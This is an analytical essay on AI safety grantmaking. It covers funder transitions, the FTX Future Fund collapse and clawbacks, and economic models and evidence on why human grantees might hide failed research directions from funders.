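The EA Funds page for the Transformative AI Fund invites applications from individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with new projects. An independent researcher could apply, but an organization seeking a second year of money for the same project would be a poor fit. The new fund excluded work on biosecurity or nuclear risk unless it involved AI, although the old fund had been open to such work. EA Funds also warned that it would reply more slowly during the new fund's first months.

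A grantee that applied to Lightcone Commons after its deadline of 23 August could expect an answer around 23 January 2027. If the grantee's money ran out at the end of September, it would wait nearly four months without funding for the decision and up to two more for payment. Lightcone Commons partly solves this by letting a funder give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. That person might pay the grantee $10,000 to keep going. If the next round awards the project money, the first $10,000 goes back into the budget; otherwise, the grantee keeps the $10,000 and the budget is not repaid. This helps only grantees who know, or are noticed by, someone with such a budget.

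### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 as part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's whole team resigned the same day, warning that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury convicted him a year later. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers never got money they had been promised, while others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

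Grantees who had already been paid risked a clawback. American bankruptcy law can require recipients to return payments a company made before it failed, so that its creditors share the losses more fairly. This can apply to recipients who did nothing wrong, and a charity that received a gift is in a weaker position than a supplier that gave equal value in return.

A hypothetical research group that spends $50,000 a month shows how much damage this can do. It received $600,000 from the Future Fund and has spent $350,000 of it. It also has $150,000 from other donors.

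- If it treats all its money as its own, it has $400,000, or eight months of runway.
- If it sets aside the unspent FTX money, it has three months.
- If the bankruptcy estate demands the full $600,000, it owes $200,000 more than it has.

The group can't know which of these applies until the estate settles, sues or runs out of time to sue. This uncertainty also makes the group hard to rescue. Open Philanthropy invited applications that November from Future Fund grantees working in its own areas, but if a donor had given this group $200,000, the money might only have gone to FTX's creditors.

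The FTX estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, this should protect anyone the estate had not already sued, unless they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not extend it. Recipients outside the United States may have to wait longer to be sure they are safe. One in New Zealand thought a claim there was unlikely but didn't expect to be completely certain until that country's six-year limit had passed.

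### What recipients did with FTX's money

Large recipients mostly had to deal with the estate directly. In January 2024 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, agreed to repay about $26.8 million (Baird, 2024). An internal investigation had concluded that the charity didn't know about the fraud. About $750,000 of the money in its American settlement had been meant for the Long-Term Future Fund, and the charity had to reassure the fund's donors that their gifts wouldn't be used to repay FTX.

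After settlement talks, BERI, the host charity that later handled money for Kairos's groups, returned everything it had received from FTX. Lightcone also settled. Small recipients were less exposed to legal claims. In court papers for its settlement with Effective Ventures, the FTX estate acknowledged that suing many of the people who had received smaller grants through that charity would have cost more than it was worth.

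Most small grantees were therefore better off financially if they waited, though they couldn't have known that in 2022. Whether they ought to keep the money was a separate question. One grantee waited until the deadline had passed and then gave the whole grant to charities that help people in poverty. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, from Elizabeth Van Nostrand's blog, discusses what to do with an unspent $6,000 from an FTX grant.

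The strongest argument for returning unspent money is that it may have belonged to FTX's customers, and giving stolen property to a charity doesn't make it the charity's. The argument is weaker for money already spent on salaries. A commenter on Van Nostrand's piece distinguished a person who had done a year's work for the grant, and would lose a year's pay by returning it, from a charity that had spent the money on its mission. A charity that repays is roughly where it would have been without the grant. That's true of its finances only if it hadn't grown. A charity that hired five people with FTX's money may have to repay it from donations meant for other work.

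A funder can also lose most of its money without any fraud, especially in a field whose donors' wealth depends heavily on AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the chance might be higher. Another comment was that money might matter less for AI safety if AI had stalled.

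A crash of this kind would not normally lead to clawbacks, since the donors would have owned what they gave, but it could leave promises unpaid. If a donor promises a group $1 million a year for three years and keeps the $3 million in AI shares, an 80% fall leaves $600,000. The donor could avoid this by paying the full amount at the start, or by selling enough shares to cover the promise on the day they make it.

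### What a successor needs

The Long-Term Future Fund could transfer applications quickly because it had already asked for permission to share them. A funder that waits until it is closing to ask has to contact every applicant, and some won't reply in time. Asking on the application form takes almost no effort. The permission should cover reports and budgets as well as the application, since a successor can use these to see what the grantee has achieved and when its money runs out.

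Records are harder to hand over than applications. Kairos asks organizers on its application form whether and when Open Philanthropy's programme supported them. This suggests that Kairos doesn't rely on having a full history of every group, though it may just find asking easier than checking old files. If the old funder passed on basic facts, such as payment dates and what it had said about renewal, both sides would save time.

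Sharing a frank private assessment of a grantee could stop a successor from repeating a mistake, but it could also keep the grantee from ever getting a fresh hearing. One reasonable rule would be for the outgoing funder to pass on the facts automatically, but to let the grantee see and answer any negative assessment before sharing it.

A file also can't replace somebody who knows the grantees. Parikh is advising the Transformative AI Fund, so its team can ask him why he funded a project or what worried him about it. When the Future Fund's staff all resigned on the same day, grantees lost the people who could have spoken with authority about their grants to another donor. A closing funder that has the money could keep one grant officer on for six months to answer such questions.

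The successor also needs money from the start. The Transformative AI Fund's $900,000 would pay for about 21 grants of the old fund's average size, so it could make grants while it looked for donors. Bridge funding for student groups would have been very cheap. At Open Philanthropy's usual rates, covering half a year of expenses for one group at each of the 51 universities in Kairos's first round would have cost between $51,000 and $255,000. Open Philanthropy could then have let every group keep its funding until the new year while organizers applied to Kairos and biosecurity and forecasting groups looked for another funder.

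## Why might a grantee hide that a direction has failed?

Researchers usually know that an idea is failing before their funder does. A method may fail on one model after another while the next progress report is still six months away. If an honest report could end their salaries, the researchers have a reason to leave the failure out. They can do so without lying, by describing the few experiments that worked and calling the rest preliminary.

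Some groups admit failure in public. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that research it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". But MIRI said that its funding was good and that it wasn't running a fundraiser that winter, so the admission put little money at immediate risk. A group whose only grant pays for the failing work has much more to lose by admitting failure.

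### What silence is worth

Suppose a group has a 24-month project grant and learns after 12 months that its direction has failed. If it says nothing, it keeps the remaining 12 months of funding and has a 25% chance of a 24-month renewal. Silence is therefore worth:

12 + 0.25 × 24 = 18 months

If the group tells the funder, the funder stops the grant and makes an exit payment worth *e* months of funding. The group also has a chance *r* of winning a new 24-month grant for a different idea. Candour pays if:

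*e* + 24*r* > 18

With a six-month exit payment, *r* must be more than one half. The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the payment and the date of the failure.

| Exit payment | Direction fails after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No chance is high enough | Over 75% | Over 50% |
| 6 months | Over 75% | Over 50% | Over 25% |
| 12 months | Over 50% | Over 25% | Over 0% |

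Early failures are the hardest to admit because the grantee has more funding left to lose. A fixed exit payment is therefore least effective early in a grant, when the funder most wants to hear about failure. A funder could correct this by paying more to grantees that report failure sooner.

The funder can afford to be fairly generous. If the group in the middle column stays silent, the funder will spend an average of 18 more months' funding on a failed direction. An exit payment worth 12 months' funding would still save it six months' worth. The new grant is an extra cost, but the funder would make it only if it liked the new idea.

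Admitting failure can still be riskier for a group than staying silent, even if both bring the same funding on average. If a group that admits failure gets a six-month payment and has a 50% chance of a new grant, it will receive 18 months of funding on average, the same as if it stayed silent. But it has a 50% chance of getting only six months, whereas a silent group is sure of at least 12. A cautious director would want better odds of a new grant before admitting failure.

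So far, hiding the failure has carried no risk. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that the funder finds out, and that a grantee who admits the failure still gets a six-month exit payment.

- If the funder finds out when it considers renewal, silence is worth 15.6 months, and candour pays if the chance of a new grant is over 40%.
- If it finds out six months earlier and stops paying, silence is worth 13.2 months, and the chance has to be over 30%.
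- If other donors then also withdraw money worth 12 months of funding, silence is worth only 8.4 months, and a chance of just over 10% is enough.

Damage to a group's reputation can therefore matter more than losing the grant. In theory, funders should grow suspicious when a group goes quiet, but laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* suggest that people aren't suspicious enough.

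Many researchers also dislike misleading a funder or spending a year on work they no longer believe in. If the group would give up six months of funding to avoid this, staying silent is effectively worth 12 months of funding instead of 18, and the chance of a new grant it needs to justify speaking up falls from 50% to 25%. A funder can therefore offer honest grantees less to encourage candour, but if it relies on their honesty alone, the most honest will lose funding by reporting failure.

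### Levitt and Snyder on paying for bad news

Economists study this kind of problem with principal-agent models, in which a principal (here the funder) pays an agent (here the grantee) for work the principal can't fully observe. Levitt and Snyder (1997) asked in *Is no news bad news?* what a principal should pay for an early warning.

In their model, the principal first announces what it will pay for each outcome. The agent then decides whether to work hard, which the principal can't see. Next, the agent privately learns how likely the project is to succeed and reports it, truthfully or not. The principal can then cancel the project or let it run and observe the outcome.

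If the principal never cancels a project, it doesn't have to pay the agent extra to report honestly. It can base the agent's pay only on the final outcome, so the agent gains nothing by lying. The principal can still use a warning in ways that don't affect the project, such as licensing another technology in case this one fails.

Cancelling is different because nobody learns how the project would have turned out, and that outcome was the principal's only evidence that the agent had worked hard. This is expensive, as a simplified example shows. Projects turn out to be promising (an 80% chance of success), doubtful (40%) or hopeless (0%). Working hard costs the agent the equivalent of $30,000 and improves the odds.

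| | Promising | Doubtful | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works hard | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Agent does little | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If every project runs to the end, hard work raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%. A success bonus of $150,000 is just enough to make the agent work hard. The principal can also cancel hopeless projects for almost nothing, because an agent with no chance of the bonus will admit that the project is hopeless in return for a token payment.

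An agent with a doubtful project, one with a 40% chance of earning the bonus, expects $60,000, so the principal has to offer that much for a warning. But agents with hopeless projects can claim the $60,000 too, and an agent who does little work has a 75% chance of being able to claim it. Under this offer, working hard raises the agent's expected pay by only $15,000, half of what the work costs the agent, so the agent will do little.

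To get the agent both to work hard and to warn about doubtful projects, the principal has to raise the success bonus to $300,000 and the warning payment to $120,000. This raises the agent's average pay from $75,000 to $180,000. Only a quarter of projects are doubtful, so the extra $105,000 is worth paying only if each doubtful project would lose the principal more than $420,000 if it weren't cancelled.

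Levitt and Snyder prove general versions of these results. The principal should pay an agent who warns of failure less than one who succeeds, but more than one who stays silent and fails. It should also commit to continuing some projects that it expects to lose money on. That promise is hard to keep after a warning. One solution is to fix the payments in advance and let the agent decide whether to cancel. A principal that can't commit may do better not to ask for warnings.

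Research grants differ from this model in two important ways. First, they mostly pay salaries, whatever the results. Levitt and Snyder note that an agent on flat pay has no reason to hide anything, but a grantee's pay is flat only until the grant ends, and a funder that hears bad news may end it sooner. In the example in months, a group that earned nothing until renewal would give up only the 25% chance of 24 months by reporting failure, so a payment of six months would be enough to get it to report. A group on salary needs another 12 months to replace the pay it would collect while staying silent.

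*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) models an agent who bears the cost of working and earns money only from success. If bad news shows that further work isn't worthwhile, then under some conditions the agent stops, and the principal doesn't have to pay for the information. A researcher on a salary has no such reason to stop.

In Kuvalekar and Ravi's model (*Rewarding Failure*, 2018), the agent benefits from every period of funding and chooses how much time to spend looking for evidence that the project has failed. They find that the principal should either pay nothing for proof of failure or pay as much as for success. Levitt and Snyder instead arrive at a payment in between, which suggests that the right amount depends heavily on the details.

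The second difference is that the principal in Levitt and Snyder's model can eventually tell a success from a failure. An AI safety funder may not know for years whether a method for detecting deception works. A failure the grantee doesn't report can then look like modest progress, so the funder can't pay less for it.

### Manso on making failure survivable

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how to get an agent to try a risky new approach when a safe one is available. In each of two periods, the agent can do nothing useful, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method that is less likely to succeed at first. The agent keeps using the new method if it works and goes back to the conventional one if it fails.

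For example, suppose a conventional method produces a useful result in half of all years. A new method has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case it produces a result in 90% of years, and otherwise it never does. The expected number of results over two years is:

- Conventional method: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- New method first: 0.45 + (0.45 × 0.9) + (0.55 × 0.5) = 1.13

The funder should prefer the group that tries the new method. But if the funder renews only grants that produce a result in the first year, a group has a 50% chance of renewal with the conventional method and a 45% chance with the new one. A group that wants to survive will therefore choose the conventional method.

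Manso proposes rewarding later success instead of early success, which the conventional method is more likely to produce. In the example, the new method produces results in both years 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the conventional one, so a reward for two successes favours the group that tried the new method. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may also pay for an early failure, because that failure is good evidence that the agent tried something new. Under such contracts, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

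Threatening to drop an agent after a failure discourages idleness, but it also makes the conventional method more attractive. When the new method is much harder for the agent than the conventional one, the second effect is stronger, and the principal should sometimes keep an agent it would rather drop. Short contracts also make risky work more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to encourage, because the principal can't promise the later reward.

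In the main version of Manso's model, both sides see whether the first year succeeded, so a group cannot hide a failure. The model is still relevant to candour, because a group that expects to survive a failure has less reason to conceal one. Groups that would lose their support after a failure will also choose safer directions, and even honest reports would not reveal the resulting loss, because these groups would have few failures to admit.

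In both models, the principal should sometimes keep paying when it would prefer to stop. Levitt and Snyder's principal continues a doubtful project to find out whether the agent worked hard, while Manso's keeps the agent but lets them abandon the failed method. Manso's policy is usually more attractive for an AI safety funder, because the funder can keep supporting a good team without paying for a year of experiments that nobody expects to work.

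### How each ending affects candour

The table applies the model, in months, to the ways support can end after a group admits halfway through its grant that its direction has failed.

| What the funder does | Months of funding the group keeps | Chance of a new grant it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops paying at once | 0 | Over 75% |
| Makes a six-month exit grant | 6 | Over 50% |
| Tapers: full pay for six months, half pay for six more | 9 | Over 37.5% |
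| Lets the grant run to its end date, then lapse | 12 | Over 25% |
| Lets the group keep its general support | 12 | Over 25% |

Letting the grant lapse looks surprisingly good for the group because it keeps all the money. If the grant is general support, the group could also use the time to produce a year of results from a better idea, which should improve its chance of a new grant.

The table doesn't show that a group given an exit grant has to get any new money from other donors, who may be put off by the exit. If the group thinks no other donor will fund it, the exit grant would have to be worth more than 18 months of funding to leave the group better off for admitting the failure. A funder that likes the team but not the direction would get more honesty by making a smaller payment and inviting the group to apply again with a new idea.

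It also matters who else gets an exit grant. Suppose the funder gives six months to every group it doesn't renew, whether or not the group warned it. A silent group then expects:

12 + (0.25 × 24) + (0.75 × 6) = 22.5 months

A group would now need a 69% chance of a new grant, rather than 50%, to make candour worthwhile. The generous policy has made candour less attractive because a group that stays silent still gets its exit grant. Levitt and Snyder suggest paying more for an early warning than for a silent failure. This is harsh on employees who had no say in what their director reported, so a funder might promise severance to all staff and reserve any further money for groups that speak up.

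A taper fits Manso's advice if the funder stays open to a new proposal while it reduces its payments, since a group that fails early then has time to succeed with something else. If the funder has already ruled out a new proposal, the taper is an exit grant paid in instalments. A series of one-year grants fits the advice poorly, because the group has to show success every year and can't count on the funder to reward a success in the third year.

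A funder can make a grantee more candid, without giving it extra money, by telling it in advance that the grant won't be renewed and that the remaining 12 months of funding are safe. The grantee then has nothing to gain from hiding a failure, unless it is also asking other donors to fund the same work and expects them to read its report.

### When an exit payment backfires

A payment for admitting failure can reward people who hardly tried. This is an example of moral hazard, where people take less care to avoid a bad result when somebody else bears part of the loss. Suppose hard work raises a group's chance of success from 20% to 60%, and success brings a 24-month renewal. The table shows how much the group gains by working hard.

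| Payment after failure | Gain from working hard |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 months |
| 6 months | 0.4 × (24 − 6) = 7.2 months |
| 18 months | 0.4 × (24 − 18) = 2.4 months |

The objection is therefore strong against large payments but fairly weak against small ones. Levitt and Snyder, like Manso, accept that paying for failure weakens effort and respond by making the reward for success larger. A funder could do this by offering a successful group a longer renewal.

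A funder can also look for direct evidence of effort. It could make the exit payment depend on a clear account of what the group tried, with the code and data. A group that had done very little would find this difficult to produce. This works better for experiments than for theoretical work, where a year of hard thinking may leave only a few pages of notes.

A generous offer for declaring failure can also persuade a group to give up work that is going reasonably well. If the offer is 12 months' payment and a 50% chance of a new 24-month grant, declaring failure brings an expected 24 months of funding. A group with 12 months left and a 40% chance of a 24-month renewal expects only 21.6 months if it carries on, so it would gain by declaring failure. Li describes a related danger. If a principal pays more after bad news to keep a discouraged agent working, an agent who has had no bad news may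 falsely report some.

Exit payments may also attract weaker applicants. A six-month payment made only if the project fails is worth 2.4 months on average to a group with a 60% chance of success, but 4.8 months to one with a 20% chance. A Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker warned in *Select examples of adverse selection* (2023) that other funders sometimes have a good reason for passing over a well-known project. A funder known for generous exit payments could expect more applications from such projects.

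Manso leaves this problem for future research, but *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) offers a partial answer. In its model, agents know more than the principal about their own prospects, and the principal offers two contracts. One pays only for success, and the other also pays a smaller amount after failure. Agents with good prospects choose the first, and agents with poor prospects choose the second.

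A funder could imitate this by letting applicants choose either a 24-month renewal if they succeed and nothing if they fail, or an 18-month renewal if they succeed and a six-month exit payment if they fail.

| Chance of success | Value of the first offer | Value of the second offer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14.4 months | 13.2 months |
| 20% | 4.8 months | 8.4 months |

The funder learns something about each group's real expectations from its choice. However, Khalil and colleagues find that paying for failure helps only under certain conditions, including that the experiments are accurate and that the agents' private knowledge matters a great deal. In their model, the principal also wants to hire both kinds of agent. If a funder would rather not support the weaker group at all, the second offer may mainly encourage that group to apply.

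### What the models leave out

In all these models, the agent has a fact to report about the project's prospects, but researchers often have only an opinion. Soares wasn't sure why MIRI's research had failed, and for many projects it isn't clear whether they have failed. If a detection method breaks on larger models, its inventor may think it needs another six months while the funder thinks it will never work. Both can be sincere. A large exit payment might persuade the inventor to stop arguing, but it wouldn't settle which of them is right.

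The funder may also wrongly take an honest report of failure as a sign of bad judgement. An employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser described a research push from 2020 and 2021 as "absolutely the right bet", even though it had produced essentially nothing. An employee is hardly neutral, but a sensible bet can fail. If funders treat every failure as bad judgement, a group that admits failure has little chance of a new grant, whatever the official policy is.

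Researchers can also deceive themselves. After two years on an idea, a researcher may sincerely blame each bad result on the experiment. A payment for admitting failure can't directly motivate someone who doesn't believe they have failed. It might still help a little, since people probably find bad news easier to face when it won't cost them their income. Agreeing in advance on a result that would count as failure helps more, because the researcher then has to explain away a test they accepted when they had less at stake.

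Finally, the models treat the grantee as one person, but a research group's members have different prospects. Suppose a director has a 60% chance of a new grant after admitting failure. With a six-month exit payment, candour is worth 20.4 months to the director, more than the 18 months from silence. A colleague whose skills suit only the old direction might have a 10% chance of a place on the new grant, which makes candour worth 8.4 months. A loyal director may stay silent for that colleague's sake. Individual severance would help, though perhaps not enough. Among company managers, severance does less to bring out bad news when losing the job would cost them more, according to *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?*

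The people who first learn that a direction has failed may also stay quiet out of loyalty. A junior researcher who ran the failed experiments may know months before the director accepts it, but if the researcher bypasses the director and tells the funder, colleagues could lose their jobs and the researcher could lose a reference.

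## Do longer and safer funding terms make grantees more candid?

Safer funding terms make people more willing to try things that might fail, but it's less clear that they make people more willing to admit failure. The most careful studies measured risk-taking, and the available surveys on candour don't compare grantees on different terms. There are a few public admissions of failure in AI safety, but they are hard to interpret because nobody can count the failures that went unreported.

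### A laboratory test of safer terms

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested Manso's theory that people explore more when they can survive an early failure. They ran experiments with 379 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In the main experiment, each participant managed a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, its price, and the colour, sugar and lemon content of the drink. In a letter, the "previous manager" described a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district and mentioned never having tried to sell anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

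The participants worked under five pay schemes.

| Group | People | Pay | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | $0.50 a round | 60% |
| Performance pay | 46 | Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Exploration | 47 | Half the profits from the last ten rounds | Over 80% |
| Exploration with a threat | 71 | The same, but the game ended after ten rounds if profits were below $8 | 45% |
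| Threat with a payment | 78 | The same, plus $2.50 if the game ended early | 65% |

Participants who could fail without penalty in the first half did best. The threat of an early end removed most of this advantage because it pushed people towards the safe recipe, which was good enough to keep them in the game. In the first ten rounds, the group that could fail without penalty chose a location outside the business district 82% of the time, compared with 47% for those under threat.

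The $2.50 payment works like an exit grant. Somebody making a profit of $1 a round would have earned $5 in the last ten rounds, so the payment replaced half of what they lost, as six months of funding would for a group with 12 months left. The payment raised the share of choices outside the business district from 47% to 59%.

But the evidence for the payment is weaker than the table suggests. The last two percentages leave out the people whose game ended early, who made up 18% of one group and 27% of the other. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and compared where each person was selling after ten rounds, the payment's benefit was small enough that it could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that a threat of termination discourages exploration, but only weak evidence that an exit payment offsets this effect.

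The fixed-wage group's results suggest that security alone may not lead to useful reports of failure. Exploring couldn't lower these participants' pay, but only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the exploration group. Without such records, even an honest researcher can't give a useful account of a failure. The problem may be smaller for AI safety researchers, who presumably care more about their work than most people care about a simulated lemonade business.

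Participants may also have taken the exploration contract as a hint to experiment, since the first ten rounds didn't count toward their pay. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both the exploration and the performance contracts, then assigned each person one of them by die roll. Of the 38 who got the exploration contract, 69% ended at the best location. This was lower than in the main experiment, but the group was too small to show whether the hint mattered.

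*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the study as under way in March 2026.

Even a perfect replication wouldn't test candour, because the computer recorded every sale and no participant could hide a bad round. The stakes were also low, since participants earned about $24 for an hour's work. A director who might have to lay off nine people has much more reason to avoid risks, and to keep quiet about those that turn out badly.

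### Howard Hughes investigators

The best field evidence comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with similar scientists who relied on government grants from the NIH.

Howard Hughes typically appoints a scientist for five years and usually renews the appointment at least once. It funds the person, so the scientist can drop a failing idea without asking permission. If it doesn't renew the appointment, it keeps paying for another two years while the scientist looks for other money. By contrast, a standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

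Howard Hughes picks outstanding scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 prize winners. They used each person's earlier record, including career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and highly cited papers, to estimate the chance that Howard Hughes would appoint them. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. Then they compared how each group's output changed over time.

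The investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

Azoulay and colleagues see the extra flops as a sign that the investigators took more risks. However, the investigators also published more papers overall. If they published 39% more papers and 35% more flops, each paper was no more likely to flop than before, though it was about 40% more likely to be a top paper. This calculation is rough because Azoulay and colleagues estimated the number of flops by a slightly different method. The investigators also moved further from their old subjects and worked on newer topics, which is better evidence of risk-taking.

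The matching removes fixed differences in ability between the two groups, but the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something bold. The investigators also had more money, more prestige and better feedback, so the study can't show how much the two years of funding after non-renewal contributed. They didn't publish more papers per dollar.

Two details matter for AI safety funders. First, the investigators' output pulled ahead only four or five years after their appointment, by which time most AI safety grants would have reached the end of at least one term. Second, Howard Hughes was more forgiving at the first review than at the second. About 16% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and their achievements did little to predict which ones. At the second, 28% lost it, and achievements mattered much more.

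This study doesn't measure candour either, because a rarely cited paper isn't an admission of failure, and an experiment that a scientist quietly abandons produces no paper. Azoulay and colleagues tell a more relevant story about the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals, but he put almost all his effort into it, knowing that his funding would end if it failed. It worked, the NIH renewed his grant, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. A scientist who took the same gamble and lost would have had good reason to say little about it.

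### What nonprofits tell their funders

Surveys come closer to measuring candour. In 2013 the Center for Effective Philanthropy found that only 52% of nonprofit leaders thought their foundation funders were aware of their challenges. Leaders who felt able to speak openly were more likely to think their funders were aware. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *48% of Charity Leaders Say Foundations Are Oblivious to Their Needs* reports that many nonprofits avoided the subject because they feared losing grants. Speaking openly could make funders more aware, but it's also easier to be honest with a funder who already knows about the problem.

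There was a similar gap 12 years later. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *A Sector in Crisis* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews from August and September 2025. It reports that 93% of foundation leaders thought their foundation had been effective in understanding its grantees' challenges, but only half of nonprofits said the same of their funders. The center's *Nonprofits in Crisis* suggests that uncertain funding may stop nonprofits from admitting how precarious they are. That is plausible, but the gap would look the same if nonprofits had described their problems fully and funders had underestimated those problems.

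Grantees sometimes stay silent for reasons other than fear. The Center for Effective Philanthropy found that in February 2025, nearly half of nonprofits hadn't talked to any of their foundation funders about how the political climate was affecting their work. Few funders would blame a grantee for the political climate, so some of these conversations probably didn't happen because nobody started them. In research the Center published, Open Road Alliance, which helps projects that run into unexpected trouble, found that over 60% of the funders it studied didn't ask grantees what could go wrong.

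Foundations in the same research said they agreed to 94% of requests for extra money. This is weak evidence that nonprofits have little to fear from speaking up, because the figure covers only requests that were made, and a grantee who expected a refusal would probably not have asked. Asking for help with an unexpected cost is also much easier than telling a funder that the idea it paid for doesn't work.

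Some foundations let the Center for Effective Philanthropy ask their grantees a more direct question: "How comfortable do you feel approaching the Foundation if a problem arises?" According to the Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Funder-Grantee Relationships*, grantees answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and those whose main contact at the foundation had changed in the past six months rated it significantly lower on most questions in the survey. A long grant may therefore improve candour less if the person who made it leaves before it ends.

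The Ford Foundation's *In our Grantee Perception Report, there's room for improvement* reports that Ford's grantees were less comfortable approaching it with a problem than a typical funder's grantees were. Many also described Ford as "changing" or "confusing" and were unsure where it was heading. The two findings may be connected, since a grantee that doesn't know what its funder will want next year has good reason to be careful about what it reveals.

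Foundations are often no more open about failure than their grantees. In a 2018 survey of 119 foundation chief executives, 37% said they hesitated to share information about failures and 34% felt pressure from their boards to withhold it (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says*, 2018). These executives have fairly secure jobs and no grant to lose. Safer funding would remove one reason for grantees to stay silent, but they would still find failure embarrassing to admit.

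An AI safety funder could learn more by asking its own grantees the question about comfort and comparing answers from those with three months of funding left and those with 18 months left. Somebody outside the funder should collect the answers, because grantees with the most to hide would have a reason to tell the funder they felt comfortable. The comparison would still be imperfect, because funders tend to give longer grants to people they already get on with.

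### Public admissions in AI safety

In December 2020, MIRI said that its main research since 2017 had largely failed. This is a useful case because MIRI also published its finances. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had already given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. The news was therefore probably less of a shock to Open Philanthropy than it would have been to an enthusiastic funder.

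MIRI (2020) announced another grant from Open Philanthropy that April, of about $7.7 million over two years. With the rest of an earlier award, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. MIRI was therefore only halfway through two years of support from its main funder when it admitted the failure.

MIRI had reported "steady progress" on this research a year before it admitted failure in 2020, while saying that the concrete results had been disappointing. The 2020 admission was incomplete because MIRI had kept most of the work secret. Other researchers learned that the attempt had failed but not which ideas to avoid.

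The failure still hurt MIRI, even though it had money. Some researchers left because the new plans didn't suit their skills. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and $5.4 million in 2022, after it had scaled back.

Donors as a group did not punish the admission. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), published five months later, announced $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who had given about $1 million in 2017, and $4.4 million from Buterin. These gifts are weak evidence that candor attracts donations, because cryptocurrency prices were soaring and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) notes that cryptocurrency donors have historically given more in boom years. The gifts also came from people other than the funder of the failed research, so they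 don't show how that funder reacted.

MIRI has since made other admissions. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon, repeated the 2020 verdict and added that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little of the technical progress that safe AI would require. He wrote that policy and communications would now come first, but included a dissent from a colleague, who argued that research was still what MIRI did best. The third admission is the employee's comment, during the 2025 fundraiser, about the failed research push of 2020 and 2021.

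| MIRI's admission | Money at the time | What donors did next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020: its main research had largely failed | About $4.4 million from Open Philanthropy for 2021 | Two cryptocurrency donors gave $20 million in May 2021 |
| 2024: technical work had made too little progress | At least $5.6 million reserved for 2025 | MIRI held no fundraiser until December 2025 |
| 2025 fundraiser: a research push had produced essentially nothing | About $10 million in reserves | The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, and two donors then gave $12.9 million |

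All three admissions came before the money ran out. The third was the riskiest because MIRI was asking the public for donations, but its reserves would still have covered about 15 months of its planned budget. MIRI then received $12.9 million, including $10 million from Moskovitz, who with Tuna had supplied most of the money for the 2020 grant. So a major donor to the failed research was willing to support MIRI again more than five years later, though for very different work.

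The Center for AI Policy is an example of candor after funding runs out. A former employee publicly discussed its mistakes after it failed to find new funders. An organization in that position has no funding left to lose by being honest, and one with years of funding also risks little. The theory predicts that the groups most likely to stay quiet are those in between, with a few months of money and a renewal decision coming, though two organizations can't establish this pattern.

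A list of public admissions of failure leaves out groups that failed and said nothing. Suppose a researcher found ten admissions, eight of them from groups with secure funding. If 80 secure groups and 20 insecure ones had failed, both kinds would have admitted failure at the same rate, one in ten. Such an imbalance is plausible, because the lemonade experiment suggests that people with secure funding try more things that fail. Safer terms could therefore increase the number of admissions without making anyone more candid.

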